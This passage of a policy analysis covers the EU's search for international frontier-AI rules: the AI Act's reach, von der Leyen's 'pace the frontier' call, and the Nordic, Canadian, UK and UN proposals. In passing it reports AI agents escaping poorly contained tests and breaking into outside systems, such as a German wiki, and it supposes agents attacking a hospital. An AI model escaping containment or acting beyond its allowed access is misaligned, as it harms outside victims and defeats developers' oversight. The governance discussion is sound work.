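The54's signatories, who are calling for investment in European technology, warn that anything the EU leaves out of its 2028–2034 budget will not exist before 2035. The Commission has made the AI Office's new posts depend on the negotiations over that budget.

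## The EU's search for an international agreement

The Commission says its own rules are adequate, but it also wants international rules because the AI Office can supervise only companies that offer models in the EU. Doubling the office's staff would not change that. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and an agent that escapes from a test there can reach a European server as easily as an American one.

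### How far the AI Act reaches

The Commission could send requests to Chinese developers because the Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU. Its leverage over foreign companies comes from their sales in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose some of their European revenue after a recall.

The Commission has no such leverage over a developer with no European business. A company could train a model in Texas and test it carelessly without breaching any obligation to the Commission, even if its AI agents then broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Lyon. French prosecutors could open a criminal case, but they would need American help and could act only after the harm was done.

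A recall also has limits. It would take a model away from European customers, but the developer could keep running it in its home country and selling it elsewhere. If the developer had published the model's weights, anyone who had downloaded them would still have a copy.

OpenAI's agents had already crossed a border when they took over the German wiki. In November Virkkunen warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

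### Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier"

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can catch up. She also promised to work with Canada, the UK and other partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*.

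The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces it to his essay of 12 September. Amodei urged rival labs to slow down, let outside evaluators work inside them, and seek an exemption from American antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea, but *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that none of the three helped work out the details.

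Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed and argued that competition already gives labs an incentive to build safely. The break-ins are evidence against this, since OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard and both had neglected to isolate their tests properly.

Von der Leyen based her case largely on the companies' own warnings. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". The complaint is fair, because if the main argument for slowing down is that chief executives want to, it fails as soon as they change their minds.

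Some also doubted that the EU could bring about a slowdown. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported a mixed response from members of the European Parliament, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside the EU. Von der Leyen said the EU would bring the major labs together to discuss how public authorities could help, but gave no date and named no companies. Keating (2026), in *State of the Union*, points out that she never mentioned the United States by name, which is odd in a speech about slowing work that mostly happens there.

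The AI Act gives the Commission no direct way to slow research. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, which makes a hasty release less profitable, but the developer can go on improving the model.

The Commission might be able to do more through competition law, which it also enforces. EU law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit technical development, so labs considering a joint slowdown would want to know whether the Commission would treat it as a cartel. Von der Leyen could answer them without waiting for the US government, though they would also need an answer from the American authorities.

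### The proposals for international oversight

Several governments and the UN have put forward plans since September. By early December none of the plans had produced a working institution.

| Proposal | Main backer | What it would add | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Norway and Finland | Common standards and possibly an international institution | 26 countries had joined by 25 September |
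| Technology Stability Board | Canada | Evaluation of models before release | Under discussion |
| Manchester Compact | United Kingdom | Shared commitments on human control, disclosure and independent checks | Planned for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Multilateral framework | UN Secretary-General | Independent oversight of AI risks | Proposed for 2027 |

#### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, head the list of signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification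 and bring states together when models reach certain levels of ability.

The wording is cautious. An institution that "enables" verification might only publish methods for it, and the signatories do not propose letting it enter a laboratory or stop a release.

The demand for testing is also incomplete, because the summer's break-ins happened during tests. More tests would give models more chances to escape unless companies also had to contain them properly. The signatories call for "transparent safety protocols" but don't say whether these include containment.

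Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but the first list of signatories included only eight of the EU's 27 governments. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Three days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) listed 26 signatory countries, still without the United States and China.

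Finland and Norway have continued to seek an international agreement. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The participants promised to check whether the strongest models have dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something goes seriously wrong. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have already made more detailed commitments on both points, so the declaration matters more for companies and governments outside that system.

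Three days later, Norway and the UK agreed to cooperate in areas including AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway will focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced models when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

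#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a body like the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks to the world's banks and markets. He used to chair that board. Earlier in 2026 he compared a shutdown at Anthropic with the 2008 crisis and warned of "model risk", according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He therefore seems concerned about countries' dependence on a few foreign AI companies as well as rogue agents.

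Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the new board would evaluate models before their release. He discussed AI safety with other G20 countries in September and raised the board with his G7 counterparts a few days later, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026). On 3 December he was still telling reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

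The Financial Stability Board is an encouraging precedent because its members include the United States, China and the Commission. However, it only makes recommendations, and national authorities decide whether to turn them into binding rules. A technology board built the same way would still need regulators with legal powers, and for AI models sold in the EU that regulator would be the AI Office.

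Solomon's version would also test models itself, which would require the companies' cooperation or laws compelling them to cooperate. Uuk reports that the civil society groups behind November's open letter have asked the EU to support the board.

#### The Manchester Compact and the UN

The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

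The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement, since the United States, China and the EU are all members. But it works by consensus, so any of them could insist on weaker language. The G7 is smaller and may move faster, but China is not in it and the United States is due to chair it in 2027.

The UN includes nearly every country, and its work on AI began well before the summer. According to Stokel-Walker, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that the Dialogue brought governments, companies, academics and civil society to Geneva for two days in July 2026.

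In September, European Council President António Costa called for the UN to play a "central role" in global standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in Barbados on 23 November, urging member states to agree on a framework with independent oversight by the following year. A binding Security Council decision would be the strongest form such a framework could take, but the United States and China could each veto it.

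### The American position

An agreement without the United States would leave out the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. President Donald Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In September he brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

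Trump also opposes international AI rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had taken opposite positions. The United States also leads its own AI alliance, and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that the US plan to upgrade it met resistance in Europe.

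One argument American critics make against regulation is that it slows innovation. Virkkunen replies that rules build trust. Her reply is plausible for hospitals and banks, which may delay buying an AI product if they doubt its safety. It applies less clearly to competing developers, who may care more about having the best model than the most trusted one.

US officials and some technology executives also argue that slowing down could give China an advantage. An agreement that included China would address that concern, which trust among European customers does not, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. That would be very difficult, since even the AI Office, with its legal powers, cannot yet check companies' claims independently. Xi's call for cooperation at least gives American officials a reason to find out what checks China would accept.

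In September Virkkunen had played down the difference between the EU and the United States by pointing to American courts and state laws, but neither can commit the country to an international agreement.

### The midterm elections and the Dublin meeting

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. The Financial Times then reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global pact, hoping a weakened Trump and a backlash against technology companies would make one easier to reach. According to Uuk's summary, von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time, and Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing such rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

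The EU may be expecting too much of the election. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, Trump can veto its laws, and it cannot negotiate a treaty in his place. He also rejected global regulation about two weeks after the vote. A more realistic goal is for Congress to require American developers to test their models safely and report incidents. The EU and the United States could then align their rules without a treaty.

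On 13 November EU leaders met in Dublin with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned about the technology's dangers, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral. They discussed how to build a European AI industry and how to develop AI responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026). Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported that von der Leyen spoke of seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion, and of at least €500 billion for Europe's wider technological independence.

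Europe's developers are far enough behind that a limit on the most advanced models might not affect them. Asking others to slow down while spending heavily to catch up may therefore look awkward without being contradictory. Investment could also improve oversight. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that expertise in building the most advanced models also improves the ability to evaluate them.

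### Does the search for an agreement contradict Virkkunen?

An international agreement would complement the AI Act for models that companies sell in Europe. The EU has its own banking laws but still takes part in the Financial Stability Board, because a bank failure in New York can hurt people in Frankfurt. An AI agreement could similarly bring the Commission warnings from abroad and put some pressure on developers the Commission has no power to fine.

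But Virkkunen's statement that Europe is "well equipped" for the safety of very capable models is broader than this, and her case for international rules weakens it. If incidents are often international and likely to recur, a European law cannot protect Europeans from a laboratory whose models it does not cover.

The EU can close the gap left by the Act's exemption for pre-release testing without an international agreement. Doing so would make it easier for European negotiators to ask other governments to regulate dangerous tests, because the EU's own law would clearly regulate them.

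The Commission would contradict itself if it used the search for an international agreement as a reason to hold back on enforcing the Act in Europe. Von der Leyen and her commissioners were already wary of the disadvantages of acting alone, The New York Times reported, and other governments might take a long time to join them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress might become politically possible only after a crisis. The summer's break-ins led to many declarations but no new institution, perhaps because they did little lasting damage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models in Europe, so the Commission can enforce the Act against them without waiting for a worse incident.
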